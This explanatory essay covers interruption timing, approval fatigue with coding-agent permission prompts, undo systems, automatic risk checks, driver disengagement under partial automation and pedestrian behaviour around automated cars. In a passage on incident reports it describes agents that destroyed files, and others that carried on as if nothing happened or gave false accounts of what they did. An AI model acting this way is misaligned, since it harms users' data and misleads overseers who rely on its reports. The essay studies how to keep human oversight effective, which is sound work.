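A question disrupts people less when it comes at a natural pause in their work. In an experiment published in 2006, Brian Bailey and Joseph Konstan had a side task appear either in the middle of people's computer tasks or between them. When it appeared in the middle, people took 3% to 27% longer on the main tasks, made twice as many errors and reported 31% to 106% more annoyance than when it appeared between tasks. Researchers call the natural pauses between tasks, or between the steps of a task, *breakpoints*, and the end of a stitch might be one for a surgeon.

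An assistant cannot wait forever for a breakpoint. With *bounded deferral*, it holds a message until the person is free, but delivers it anyway after a set time. In *Balancing Awareness and Interruption*, Horvitz, Apacible and Subramani studied how long 113 office workers stayed busy. The workers had set their own rules for what counted as busy, based on their computer activity and any conversation nearby. Over three days they had 4,803 busy periods, which lasted 43 seconds on average.

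Horvitz and colleagues expected alerts to wait less than that, because an alert can arrive partway through a busy period. But an alert that arrives at a random moment is more likely to fall in a long busy period than in a short one. If busy periods have a mean length *m* and a standard deviation *s*, then

average wait = (*m*² + *s*²) / 2*m*.

The standard deviation was 52 seconds, so the average wait would be about 53 seconds. This is longer than they expected but still short enough for most messages.

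The researchers also compared a week of email for two of their colleagues with a record of when each person was busy. Delaying alerts by up to four minutes would have cut the number that arrived at a busy moment from 20 to 4 for one person and from 80 to none for the other. They calculated these figures from logs and did not delay anyone's alerts, so the study does not show how people would have felt about waiting.

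The right limit depends on the message and the person's work. Achloptas and Horvitz, in *Principles of Bounded Deferral for Balancing Information Awareness with Interruption*, treat it as a decision problem. In a simple version, the assistant should wait another minute if

chance of a pause in that minute × interruption cost saved > cost of a minute's delay.

Suppose that waiting for a pause saves the person 2 minutes, but they lose half a minute for each minute of delay. If there is a 50% chance of a pause in the next minute, waiting that minute saves 1 minute on average and loses half a minute, so the assistant should wait. If the person has been busy for an hour and the chance has fallen to 10%, waiting saves only 0.2 minutes on average, so the assistant should speak up. A surgeon may be busy for an hour at a time, so an assistant in the operating room needs to look for short pauses within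 the work.

Silence can also distract people. Iqbal and Horvitz (2010) had office workers turn off their email notifications for a week. Some checked their email less often, but others checked it more. A programmer who hears nothing from an agent may similarly keep checking whether it is stuck. A progress display that the programmer can ignore would probably help more than another alert.

### A robot that picks its moment

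*Effects of Interruptibility-Aware Robot Behavior* (Banerjee, Silva and colleagues, 2018) tested whether good timing helps people who work with their hands. The 42 participants built wooden structures in a mock factory, with breaks in between. A mobile robot repeatedly came in with its own building task and asked for help. Participants could ignore it, and it left after two minutes.

The robot first stopped at a distance and watched. For one group of 14 people, it then approached after a random delay. For the second group, software judged whether each person was free, based on their posture, gaze and nearby objects. For the third, a human operator watched the robot's video and chose when it should approach.

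| | Random timing | Software chose | Operator chose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interruptions that came during a build | 41% | 32% | 4% |
| Requests ignored per person (median) | 1.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Time until a person who had been building began to help (median) | 48 s | 21 s | 12 s |
| Rating of the robot's timing and consideration (median, out of 10) | 4 | 7 | 9 |

Better timing mainly reduced the time the robot wasted waiting and improved people's opinion of it. These gains were clearest when the human operator chose the timing. Better timing did not significantly change how many tasks people completed. The software did not significantly reduce the number of ignored requests, and its effect on how long people took to help was statistically uncertain.

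Banerjee and colleagues think hands-on work explains why people did not get more done. A pop-up window on a computer can cover the task, but a robot standing beside the table does not, so people could in effect choose their own breakpoints by finishing what they were doing before they turned to the robot.

The experiment also had limited ability to detect a gain. Everyone received the same four main builds, and counting finished tasks would not reveal extra strain or a slower build that still met its deadline. With only 14 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect. The result does suggest that a request's exact timing matters less when people can safely ignore it for two minutes, which a surgeon cannot do while a robot is holding an artery.

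### When people stop reading the questions

Coding agents that need permission for every command interrupt people much more often than this robot did. People who get too many requests gradually start approving them without reading them, which is called *approval fatigue*.

Anthropic reported in August 2026 that users of its coding agent approve 97% of its permission prompts. This alone proves little, since most of the commands are probably harmless. But paid testers caught 13.6% of planted dangerous commands, and their catch rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. They worked in a test environment with none of their own files at risk, so they may have been less careful than people doing their own work.

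In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Even among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote, 61% often approved at least one kind of action without looking closely. Reviewing the code does not make up for this, because a command can delete data or expose a password without leaving a trace in the code. Developers who knew of security incidents or risky practices approved actions without close review more often than those who did not. One possible reason is that heavy users see more incidents and also face more prompts.

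Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, analyzed 290 public reports of agents misusing files. Of these, 158 described confirmed harm, and the rest described security weaknesses or demonstrated attacks. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of the 290. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt did not make clear what the command would do (a few reports involved both). People who post such reports are not a random sample of users, so these figures do not measure how often agents cause damage. But the reports show that approval can fail even when people read the prompts. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine but can authorize any code inside that file.

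People seem to supervise agents differently as they gain experience. Anthropic's usage data from early 2026 show that people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent approve all its own actions in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for people with around 750 sessions. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching and stepping in. That may be a better use of attention, but it doesn't work when the person can't watch, such as a programmer in a meeting.

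The results above come from real people or real incidents, whereas *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulates a reviewer checking 125 actions by a coding agent. The reviewer is perfect until the number of requests exceeds its capacity. Its reliability then falls by 2 percentage points with each further request, to a minimum of 20%. With a capacity of 25 requests, 57% of the dangerous actions got through when the agent asked about every action, compared with 42% when it asked about only the riskiest 64% of actions.

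Asking less was safer because the reviewer was still alert when the riskiest actions came up. Turan acknowledges that this result follows from the assumption that reviewers tire and is not a finding about people. The paid testers' results suggest that reviewers do tire, but that they start out less alert than Turan assumes, since the testers missed most of the dangerous commands even when fresh.

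It is also hard to say which actions are dangerous. Turan used three AI personas with different attitudes to risk to label the same actions. Their agreement was only moderate, at 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Human reviewers might agree more or less.

### What a question is worth in minutes

Horvitz's approach becomes more useful for agents if it includes how likely the person is to catch a mistake. Compared with going ahead without asking,

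value of asking = chance of a mistake × share of mistakes caught × loss − cost of asking.

Suppose that an action has a 1% chance of being unwanted, and that an unwanted action would cost the user 500 minutes of repair work. A busy user catches 30% of such mistakes, and interrupting them costs 2 minutes. Asking now is then worth

0.01 × 0.30 × 500 − 2 = −0.5 minutes,

so it is worse than not asking at all. If the agent waits for a pause, the user catches 90%, and the interruption and the delay together cost only 1.5 minutes. Waiting is worth

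0.01 × 0.90 × 500 − 1.5 = +3 minutes.

If the user can undo the action, the loss falls to 20 minutes. Asking now is then worth −1.94 minutes and waiting is worth −1.32, so the agent should go ahead. The table gives the average total time lost with each choice, including time lost to mistakes that nobody catches.

| | Loss of 500 minutes | Loss of 20 minutes, with undo |
|---|---|---|
| Go ahead | 5.0 min | 0.2 min |
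| Ask now | 5.5 min | 2.1 min |
| Wait for a pause, then ask | 2.0 min | 1.5 min |

The figures are invented, but the formula shows which ones matter. The busy user must catch 40% of mistakes for asking now to break even. At the 17% that the paid testers caught early in a session, asking now would mean a net loss of 1.15 minutes, and at 5% the loss would be 1.75 minutes.

Each question also makes later ones less effective. Suppose the catch rate falls evenly from 17% to 5% over 50 prompts, about 0.24 percentage points per prompt. If 50 more questions follow, and each could prevent an average loss of 5 minutes, then one unnecessary question at the start loses the user 50 × 0.0024 × 5 = 0.6 minutes through fatigue alone. This rough estimate is almost a third of the 2 minutes that the interruption itself takes.

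A large enough loss changes the answer. If the action would destroy months of customer data, a loss of 50,000 minutes of work, asking now is worth 148 minutes and waiting for a pause is worth about 448. An agent about to erase a database should therefore always ask, preferably once the programmer is out of the meeting.

### Making mistakes cheap to correct

Undo reduces the loss itself, so it protects people even when they are not paying attention. Zhong and colleagues built this into a file system called YoloFS. An agent works as usual, but its changes stay in a holding area until the user accepts them. After each command, the system shows the agent which files changed, and the agent can restore an earlier state.

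A test of YoloFS used 11 tasks in which a routine command did hidden damage, such as a code formatter that deleted documentation. With YoloFS, the agent noticed the damage and reversed it in 8 tasks. In the other 3, it accepted the damage as normal, but the original files were still safe. Without YoloFS, the same agent let the damage happen in 10 of the 11 tasks. On 112 routine tasks, YoloFS also cut the average number of times a user had to respond from 0.9 to 0.4.

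A program simulated the user in these tests and approved every request the agents made. The tests therefore show that the files were recoverable, but not that a tired person reviewing the changes would notice the damage in the 3 remaining tasks.

Undo is useful only if somebody notices the mistake in time. If the user notices in time with probability *q*, the average loss in the earlier example is

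20*q* + 500(1 − *q*) minutes.

Going ahead is then better than waiting for a pause only if *q* is above about 69%. In the reports where Zhong and colleagues could tell when users noticed the harm, 83% noticed it immediately, but the true figure is probably lower because people don't report harm they never discover. An agent working for someone in a two-hour meeting should keep its changes reversible for much longer than two hours.

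Some actions cannot be undone. In the reports that gave enough information, 40% of the harm was unrecoverable. An agent can't take back a password it has sent to someone else, so YoloFS asks before the agent reads files in sensitive places. For messages, the best substitute for an undo is a draft. An agent can write a reply to a customer and leave it for the user to send, which keeps the action reversible without interrupting the user. LookOut did much the same with appointments, which it filled in for the user to edit and save. Even when it guessed wrong, it usually opened roughly the right part of the calendar.

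Drafts cause delay, and a user who has 40 of them to review at the end of the day could give them as little attention as 40 permission prompts. An assistant should therefore keep drafts for messages that would do real harm if they were wrong.

### Asking fewer and clearer questions

Grouping questions reduces interruptions but can encourage skimming. Suppose an agent has ten actions like the one in the example. Asking about each separately is worth 10 × 3 = 30 minutes. If a single list of all ten takes 4 minutes to read and the user catches 80% of the mistakes, the list is worth 10 × 0.01 × 0.80 × 500 − 4 = 36 minutes. The list is worth less than asking separately if the user catches fewer than 68% of the mistakes, so it has to be short enough to read properly.

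An assistant can also group its questions by asking about the whole plan before it starts. Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of the plans its coding agent proposes, but only 3% of permission prompts. People engage more with plans, although many of these rejections may come from users who preferred a different approach, not users who spotted a danger. The agent may also depart from an approved plan, so it should ask again before any step that goes beyond it, such as deleting something the plan did not mention.

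An agent could ask many of its questions before the person leaves. In the data Anthropic published in February, 13% of the agent's stops were to clarify a vague request, and 12% were to get missing passwords or access. An agent that checks for both at the start is less likely to get stuck five minutes into the person's hour-long meeting.

The wording of a question matters as well. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) notes that some products ask whether to allow an action without giving any context, which leaves the user guessing. Showing the raw command is often no better. One coding agent that Zhong and colleagues tested wrote commands of up to 330 characters for simple file operations. A busy person could much more easily judge a plain description, such as "This permanently deletes 214 video files, and there is no backup."

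Such a summary should come from a system that observes the effects, because the agent's own account may be wrong. In the reports where Zhong and colleagues could see how the agent reacted, it carried on as if nothing had happened in 68% and gave a false account of events in another 11%. Clear summaries have not yet been properly tested with busy people. In the earlier example, though, if they raised the share of mistakes a busy user catches from 30% to 45%, the value of asking now would rise from −0.5 to +0.25 minutes.

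An automatic check can also decide which actions a person needs to see. In May 2026, *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* described screening actions by risk as a promising idea that no product had adopted. In August, Anthropic made such a check the default for many users of its coding agent. The check blocks actions that look destructive, irreversible or outside the user's environment, and the agent then tries to find another way or asks the user.

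The check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands that the paid testers saw. The testers caught only six that it missed, so using both would have raised the total to 89.6%. The software developer Simon Willison points out that the check still misses 11%. In the example, missing 11% of mistakes would leave an average loss of 0.55 minutes per action. Asking about every action that passed the check would take more time than that, even if the assistant waited for a pause. But if a mistake would lose 50,000 minutes, the same 11% leaves an average loss of 55 minutes, and asking is well worth the time. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

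If the user does not answer in time, YoloFS refuses access to the sensitive file. The agent can then pause that step and continue with work that does not depend on it. If the job cannot continue, the agent should save its progress and leave a short note of what it needs, so the user does not have to reconstruct the session when they return.

### Do fewer questions mean less control?

Some researchers worry that agents are already leaving people with too little control. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that long use of automation weakens the skills and awareness people need to supervise it. A person who makes fewer decisions may understand less of what the agent is doing and make worse decisions when an important question comes up. This is a serious objection to letting an agent go ahead whenever a simple calculation favors it, because the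 calculation does not account for changes in the person's ability to catch mistakes.

However, the objection does not mean an assistant should ask about everything. Mitchell and colleagues also describe people who repeatedly approve prompts without paying attention. The researchers propose adding friction at carefully chosen points to slow people down and help them understand the situation. Before erasing a database, for example, an agent could require the user to read what it contains and then type its name. This would be too disruptive for every command but reasonable once a month.

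The number of approvals is a poor measure of control. Someone who approves 100 commands without reading them has less influence over the result than someone who rejects one bad plan. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not clearly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the automatic check. This is weak evidence that the check causes less harm, because users chose their own settings and an AI model graded the sessions, but it is no evidence that more approvals made people safer.

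A harder problem is who decides which questions to leave out. An automatic check moves that decision from the user to the company that built the check, and a company that sells an agent has a commercial reason to prefer fewer interruptions. Horvitz let LookOut's users set the two thresholds. A modern agent could similarly let people choose which possible losses it must always ask about, and keep a readable list of everything it did without asking.

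Developers seem to want something similar. When Wu and colleagues asked developers what would make them give agents more autonomy, more than half of the answers were requests for clear limits, visible actions or a way to undo those actions. These features let someone who was busy at the time find out later what happened and still change it.

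## Will people grow careless or take advantage if the machine always protects them?

Defensive behavior could protect people less if they respond to it by taking less care. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1975 that drivers with better safety equipment take more risks, which offsets the benefit. Researchers call this *risk compensation*. Gerald Wilde went further, arguing that people have a preferred level of risk and behave more riskily whenever a safety measure takes them below it. If Wilde was right, protecting people would achieve little in the long run. But researchers dispute both theories, especially Wilde's, according to *Pedestrians’ perceived vulnerability and observed behaviours relating to crossing and passing interactions* (Hulse, 2022).

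Applied to AI systems, the objection is that supervisors will stop supervising, co-workers will stop keeping out of the machine's way, and strangers will exploit a machine that always yields. So far, only the claim about supervisors has strong evidence.

### Drivers who stop watching

Researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology lent people cars for a month and recorded how they drove. Ten of them drove a Volvo with Pilot Assist, which steers and controls the speed while the driver supervises. By the end of the month, these ten were more than 3 times as likely to show signs of disengagement as at the start, and 17 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel (IIHS, *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation*, 2020).

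IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) reports two later studies. In the first, 29 people drove the same Volvo model for four weeks and ate, groomed themselves and used electronics more often with Pilot Assist than without it. According to the abstract of the study's paper, *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers*, two groups of ten became more distracted in the second half of the month. The third group, nine frequent highway drivers, was distracted more than 30% of the time throughout.

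The second study followed 14 people who had never used partial automation as they drove a Tesla for a month, including about 12,000 miles with Autopilot on. The car reminded them to pay attention 3,858 times, or about once every three miles. Between the first week and the fourth, the rate of reminders rose by 26%, but the rate at which reminders escalated into stronger alarms fell by 64%, because the drivers had learned to nudge the wheel in time. They also looked away from the road more often around each reminder. About half the reminders came when the driver already had a hand on the wheel, which may have taught people to treat them as a nuisance.

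These studies were small, used older cars and did not measure crashes, but they all found that people watch less when the car does most of the driving. The drivers may have lost focus because the car took over their work, not because it protected them. Emergency braking doesn't reduce the driver's work, and it acts so rarely that many drivers may forget about it. The results are a stronger argument against automating most of a task and asking someone to watch than against protecting people in the background.

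### The sleeping drivers

In September 2026, the US congressman Raja Krishnamoorthi called for federal action over people who appear to sleep in moving Teslas. His letter cites 43 videos that NBC News had found, 17 of them from 2026, according to Claims Journal's *House Democrat Urges US Action Over Sleeping Tesla Drivers* (2026). In it, he asks whether the US road safety regulator has tested Tesla's safeguards when something blocks the camera that watches the driver, or when drivers wear sunglasses or hats to interfere with it.

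Tesla says that its systems require "fully attentive" drivers with their hands on the wheel. Krishnamoorthi argues that manufacturers need safeguards against misuse they can foresee. Tesla has known about the problem since at least 2023, when it recalled about 2 million cars to better ensure that drivers pay attention.

We can't tell from forty-three videos how common this is, and some may be staged. But in interviews for Nordhoff, Hagenzieker and Lee's *It's just another car driving* (2025), some people who live among automated cars reported seeing inattentive or sleeping Tesla drivers, and one said such a car had hit theirs from behind. Drivers who fall asleep and still get home safely are also more tempted to sleep at the wheel again.

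### A rating that penalizes over-reliance

Euro NCAP says one condition in its safety rating is meant "to prevent overreliance". A car that offers assisted driving can earn the rating's 25 driver-monitoring points only if the assistance system scores at least 50% in each of two tests. One covers how well the car monitors the driver while assistance is on, and the other, called Driving Collaboration, covers what happens when the driver steers.

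In the Driving Collaboration test, a driver steers as if to avoid a pothole while the car is keeping itself in its lane. Twenty of the 25 points depend on whether the system keeps helping during this movement and responds properly to lane changes, so a system that switches off whenever the driver steers cannot reach 50%. Drivers may stop steering if they have to turn the system back on each time. IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* reports a survey of 1,260 owners of cars with partial automation. Owners whose systems allowed shared steering were 40% to 48% less likely to say they would keep their hands off the wheel in situations that make most drivers nervous. The survey recorded only what people said they would do, and different cars may attract different drivers.

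Euro NCAP also grades the assistance itself, using what it calls the balance principle:

assistance competence = the lower of the vehicle assistance score and the driver engagement score.

A car that scores 90 for assistance and 60 for engagement gets 60, so adding more assistance won't raise its score until the manufacturer does more to keep the driver engaged. A system that detects hands only by the turning force on the wheel gets no points for hand detection, which discourages the design that the Tesla drivers learned to satisfy with a nudge. Cars can earn extra points by locking drivers out of assistance for the rest of the journey after three distractions within 30 minutes.

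These are incentives, not legal requirements, so a manufacturer can do without the points. The testers are also new to the car, so the tests would not reveal a trick that drivers discover after a month.

### Do workers stop keeping clear?

There is little comparable evidence about co-workers. The robot-arm experiments by Manzardo and colleagues and by Bricher and Müller tested people on short tasks, so they cannot show whether someone reaches closer to an arm after months of safe work beside it. Employers could find out by recording where people stand over several shifts, as Bajrami and colleagues did, then repeating the recordings six months later and comparing the distances.

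With speed and separation monitoring, a worker who comes closer mainly delays the work, because the arm slows down or stops. Other protections could lose some of their benefit, but a worker can undo only so much of it just by paying less attention. In the earlier example, an attentive worker at the assembly bench dodges 99% of the arm's dangerous movements. A safeguard that prevents more than 99% of those movements would therefore leave the worker safer than before, even if they never dodged again.

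This calculation assumes that the worker doesn't also reach into the arm's path more often. If they did so ten times as often, the safeguard would have to prevent more than 99.9%. Someone who has spent a year beside an arm that always stops may also reach past an older one that doesn't. A factory with both kinds should put a barrier around the older machine instead of relying on people to remember which is which.

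### A game of chicken at the crosswalk

In the game of chicken, two drivers speed toward each other and the one who swerves loses. *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles* (Millard-Ball, 2016) applies this game to pedestrians and cars. Pedestrians usually give way today, even where they have the right of way, because they have far more to lose and the driver may be drunk or distracted. If autonomous cars always stop, pedestrians can cross whenever the car has room to brake.

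A simple version of the pedestrian's choice shows why reliability matters so much. If *q* is the chance that the car fails to stop, a pedestrian who cares only about time and safety should step out when

(1 − *q*) × time saved > *q* × cost of a collision.

Suppose, using invented figures, that crossing in front of an approaching car saves a pedestrian 10 seconds, and that the pedestrian would give up 10 million seconds, almost four months, to avoid a collision. If a human driver fails to stop once in 10,000 times, the expected loss from a collision is 1,000 seconds, so waiting is better. If an automated car fails once in 100 million times, the expected loss is 0.1 seconds, so crossing is better.

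Millard-Ball, whose full analysis appeared in a planning journal in 2018, expects this to make automated cars slow in dense cities. Cities could respond by putting up fences and enforcing jaywalking laws more strictly, or by giving more streets to pedestrians.

### What pedestrians have done so far

Survey answers fit the prediction. *Wait or cross?* (2026) cites a 2022 questionnaire in which 493 Australians said that, in risky situations, they would be more willing to cross in front of automated cars than human-driven ones.

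Observations of real behavior mostly show more caution. Hulse watched 330 people encounter driverless shuttle pods in a London space shared by pedestrians and vehicles. According to a TRL project report, 66 of them were crossing and 264 were passing a pod or being passed by one. People were bold at first when crossing, but became less so, and most gave way when passing. *Human-Centered Design for Connected Automation* (2025) cites a 2020 field study that found no clear difference in how pedestrians behaved around automated and human-driven vehicles.

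*Modeling Vehicle-Type-Specific Pedestrian Crash Avoidance Behavior in Safety-Critical Interactions* (Pu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) studied dangerous encounters in data from six US cities. Pedestrians seemed to react faster and yield more often to automated cars. However, the only automated cars in the data were test vehicles with conspicuous sensors, and some of the results come from simulated pedestrians trained on the data.

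Many of these people probably had little experience with automated cars, whereas Millard-Ball's prediction is about people who have learned that the cars always stop. The residents Nordhoff and colleagues interviewed did have experience with them. Being more cautious was among their most common responses, but some road users cut the cars off, slowed them down or crossed recklessly in front of them.

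Trust can also grow quickly. In *The Formation of Trust in Autonomous Vehicles after Interacting with Robotaxis* (2025), Chang, Yi and colleagues had 33 people in China spend 20 minutes repeatedly crossing a road that robotaxis used. Their trust in the cars rose, and people who reported more careless habits as pedestrians trusted them more. Chang and colleagues suggest this was because the cars always responded safely to people's mistakes. The study did not measure whether people later took more risks.

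Some people do take advantage. KQED describes two men who blocked a Waymo robotaxi with a woman inside, after one of them stood in front of it at a red light. Waymo called such cases "exceedingly rare" and said it provided about 100,000 rides a week. Human Progress' *Waymo’s Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* reports that the company has also made its cars "confidently assertive" because passive cars were disruptive. But its example is a car stuck behind a double-parked vehicle and doesn't involve pedestrians.

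People both tease and help small robots. *Walking with Robots* (2026) cites early observations of children playing with a robot's sensors, and a study in Tallinn in which passers-by freed delivery robots stuck in the snow.

### Threats that absorbed people cannot see

Camara and Fox (2022) argue in *Unfreezing autonomous vehicles with game theory, proxemics, and trust* that a vehicle may need to pose a credible threat of hitting pedestrians, or of causing them some smaller discomfort, because one that always yields can get stuck in a crowd.

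In theory, the threat can be tiny. Suppose that whoever yields loses a time *t*, and that a collision costs each side the equivalent of a time *C*. If the other side goes ahead with probability *p*, then going ahead costs *pC* on average and yielding costs *t*. The two are equal when

*p* = *t* / *C*.

If a delay lasts 3 seconds and a collision is as bad as losing a million seconds, each side should go ahead 3 times in a million. They collide only if both go ahead, which happens about 9 times in a trillion encounters.

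But an absorbed pedestrian isn't playing this game and keeps walking every time, which raises the chance of a collision more than 300,000-fold, to 3 in a million. The threat would fall almost entirely on people who cannot respond to it.

Soni and Fox (2026), in *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle*, tested a version of the game with a real vehicle. Twenty-seven people each crossed its path 20 times. The vehicle moved at up to 0.2 m/s, and a passenger could stop it at any moment. People behaved as if a collision would be only as bad as a delay of about 3 seconds, probably because they knew the vehicle was unlikely to hurt them. The passenger made three emergency stops, all for participants who later said they had been deliberately testing the passenger and would have been less aggressive without this protection. This is direct evidence of people exploiting a safeguard, although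 it happened in only 3 of 540 crossings, in an experiment where little could go wrong.

A threat is safer if it works only on people who notice it. A delivery robot could creep forward to signal for room to pass, while staying slow enough to stop. An attentive pedestrian might step aside, and a distracted one would not be hurt. Some people would learn that the robot would stop for them, but they would only delay it.

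### Does the carelessness outweigh the protection?

Protection is still worthwhile if it prevents more harm than the extra carelessness causes. If a safeguard leaves a fraction *r* of the original harm per risky situation, and people get into *k* times as many such situations, then

new harm = *r* × *k* × old harm.

In the simulator experiments by Lee and colleagues, an early warning cut distracted drivers' collisions by 81%, so *r* was 0.19. Drivers would have to be distracted more than five times as often to cancel the benefit. If they were distracted three times as often, they would still have 43% fewer collisions than without the warning. These estimates are rough, because longer distractions may be more dangerous than short ones.

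Waymo's figures are a more direct comparison, because they include the effects of anything other road users do in response to its cars. *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that Waymo's data show its robotaxis are much less likely than human drivers to be in serious-injury crashes. It also reports that a CNN investigation found the cars had close calls with pedestrians and cyclists and disrupted emergency services.

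More assertive pedestrians are not necessarily a problem either. Hulse describes a street in New Zealand where vehicles had priority in 91% of encounters. Two years after the city turned it into a shared space, pedestrians had priority in 53%. Giving pedestrians priority more often was presumably one aim of the redesign. Similarly, a pedestrian who uses a marked crosswalk because cars now reliably stop is using a right that was previously dangerous to rely on, not exploiting the cars.

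Withdrawing protection to keep bystanders alert makes little sense, because they never agreed to watch the machine. A car can require a driver who turns on partial automation to keep watching, since the driver agreed to do so. The same person may need different treatment at different times. A surgical robot could require the surgeon's attention before it starts a new step, but it should not do so in the middle of a stitch.

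### Who is responsible for looking?

European law puts much of this responsibility on the manufacturer. The EU's Machinery Regulation of 2023 requires manufacturers to design for the intended use and for "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which it defines as use that the instructions do not intend but that may result from "readily predictable human behaviour". The earlier examples of the chess-playing child and the falling connector would probably fit this definition.

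Manufacturers must first remove or reduce the danger through design, then add protective measures for what remains, and only then warn people about any risk that is left. They therefore cannot rely on a sign telling workers to watch the arm instead of making the arm stop. The regulation covers many machines that the industrial robot standard leaves out, such as delivery robots, but not ordinary cars. A correction in July 2023 set its starting date as 20 January 2027. The directive it replaces has essentially the same definition.

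Foreseeable misuse does not cover everything a person might do. A manufacturer could argue that nobody could have predicted a particular trick for defeating a camera, but that argument is weaker once videos of the trick are circulating.

When an inattentive person gets hurt, courts often divide the fault. In most US states, someone who loses $100,000 and is 30% to blame can recover $70,000. Many states award nothing once the injured person's share of the fault reaches or passes half, and a few award nothing if the person was at fault in almost any way. An injured worker can usually claim workers' compensation whether or not they were paying attention, but generally cannot sue their employer.

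An inattentive person may also be the one supervising the machine, and their inattention can hurt someone else. In 2019, a Tesla driver in Florida who was using Autopilot reached for a dropped phone, and the car killed a young woman standing by the road and badly injured her boyfriend. In 2025, a jury assigned 67% of the fault to the driver and 33% to Tesla, holding the company responsible for its design even though the driver had a duty to watch the road.

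New EU rules on defective products let courts reduce compensation when the injured person was partly at fault. But under their preamble, manufacturers should foresee a machine user's lack of concentration and the behavior of children. The rules apply to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026.

France goes further for road accidents. Under a 1985 law, a pedestrian injured by a motor vehicle receives compensation for the injury even if they were careless, unless their fault was inexcusable and the only cause of the accident. Children under 16 and people over 70 receive it even then, unless they deliberately sought the harm.

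## How can behavior toward distracted people be tested?

The most developed test procedure is for cars. Euro NCAP's *Driver Monitoring Test Procedure* (SD-202, 2026) describes how laboratories check whether a car treats a distracted driver differently from an attentive one. At least two months before testing, the manufacturer sends Euro NCAP a dossier explaining what the car can detect and how it responds. The laboratory then checks a sample of these claims on a test track, where a test driver acts distracted.

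### Looking away on cue

In a warning test, the driver watches the road for four seconds and then looks at something else, such as the glovebox, the passenger's face or a phone. There are three ways to do this, each with a time limit:

- turning the head, within 0.48 seconds
- moving mainly the eyes, within 0.16 seconds
- leaning the upper body, within 1 second

The limits make runs comparable between drivers and laboratories. For a single long look away, the manufacturer declares in advance when the car will warn the driver. The declared time must be 3 to 4 seconds after the look begins, and the car must warn within 0.2 seconds of it.

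When Euro NCAP tests a car's driver monitoring, it randomly chooses where the driver looks from the places where the manufacturer claims the system works. The driver also wears a baseball cap, brimless hat, face mask or dark sunglasses, chosen at random. This makes it harder for a manufacturer to tune a car to a few known tests. A Euro NCAP representative told Auto Express that everyone knew the formula for getting five stars, so the organization would vary its tests from 2026. Dark sunglasses may hide the driver's eyes from the camera. If that stops the monitoring from working, Euro NCAP requires the car to tell the driver within ten seconds.

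The laboratory also checks whether the car reacts earlier for an inattentive driver. The driver first approaches a target, such as a dummy car, while watching the road, and the laboratory records when the car warns or brakes as the attentive baseline. In later runs, the driver looks away at least two seconds before that point, and the car must react earlier than the baseline by the required 200 milliseconds on average. Suppose the car warns an attentive driver 2.0 seconds before a collision, and an inattentive one 2.25, 2.18 and 2.26 seconds before it. The average for the inattentive driver is 2.23 seconds, so the car passes, even though the second run fell short of 2.2 seconds.

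Another run tests how quickly the car enters high-sensitivity mode, which it must do within one second. The driver looks away only 1.3 to 1.5 seconds before the car should react, so a car that takes two seconds to enter the mode will react too late.

A car that gives too many false distraction alerts could still pass these tests, so a test driver also takes it onto public roads and notes each nuisance intervention, such as a distraction alert when the driver is looking at the road or a drowsiness alert when the driver is wide awake. Euro NCAP may withhold or withdraw points if a feature causes serious problems of this kind, but the procedure sets no limit on the number of false alerts. Taking notes while driving is also distracting, so it would be better to have a passenger keep the log or to use a voice recorder.

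### What acting leaves out

An actor pretending to be distracted is good enough for testing a camera or automatic brakes. The brakes engage without the driver's input, so the car stops in the same distance whether or not the distraction is real.

In SD-202 tests, the driver knows a warning is coming and looks back at the road afterward because the instructions require it. The tests can therefore show that the car gave a warning on time, but not that the warning would get the attention of someone absorbed in a message. Acting also can't reproduce the behavior of a driver who looks at the road while thinking about something else, or the tricks drivers learn over a month. The Tohoku wheelchair study had a similar weakness, because the students who texted knew they were about to meet a robot.

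Researchers can test defensive behavior with an actor, or even a dummy, as long as the behavior needs no response, but to test a call for attention they need people who are actually busy.

### Giving people something real to do

Researchers usually distract people by giving them a second task, such as counting passes, flying a plane or answering questions about a recording. A good task has a score, so the researcher can check that people were working on it. It should also be hard enough to leave little attention to spare, and people need a reason to do it well, such as payment for each correct answer.

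The score also measures the damage that the machine does to the person's own work:

task loss = (score alone − score beside the machine) / score alone.

Someone who finds 60 words in a puzzle when alone and 54 beside a robot has a task loss of 10%. The researcher also needs to record where the person looked, because the loss alone does not show whether the robot interrupted them or they chose to watch it.

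Qu, Fronk and colleagues (2026), in *Better Situational Awareness in AR-HRC?*, used word searches in a simulated search-and-rescue mission. A four-legged robot explored a cluttered room and marked tables where it needed human help. Participants walked to each table and did a word search for 30 to 60 seconds while the robot kept exploring. The researchers measured awareness while participants walked between tables, not while they did the puzzles. The results therefore apply to people dividing their attention between a robot, a map and obstacles. Someone absorbed in a puzzle would presumably have noticed less.

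### Stopping the task to ask questions

Qu and colleagues measured awareness with freeze probes, in which the researcher suddenly stops the task, hides the scene and asks what was happening just before. In the usual version, the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique, the questions cover what the person perceived, whether they understood what it meant, and whether they could predict what would happen next.

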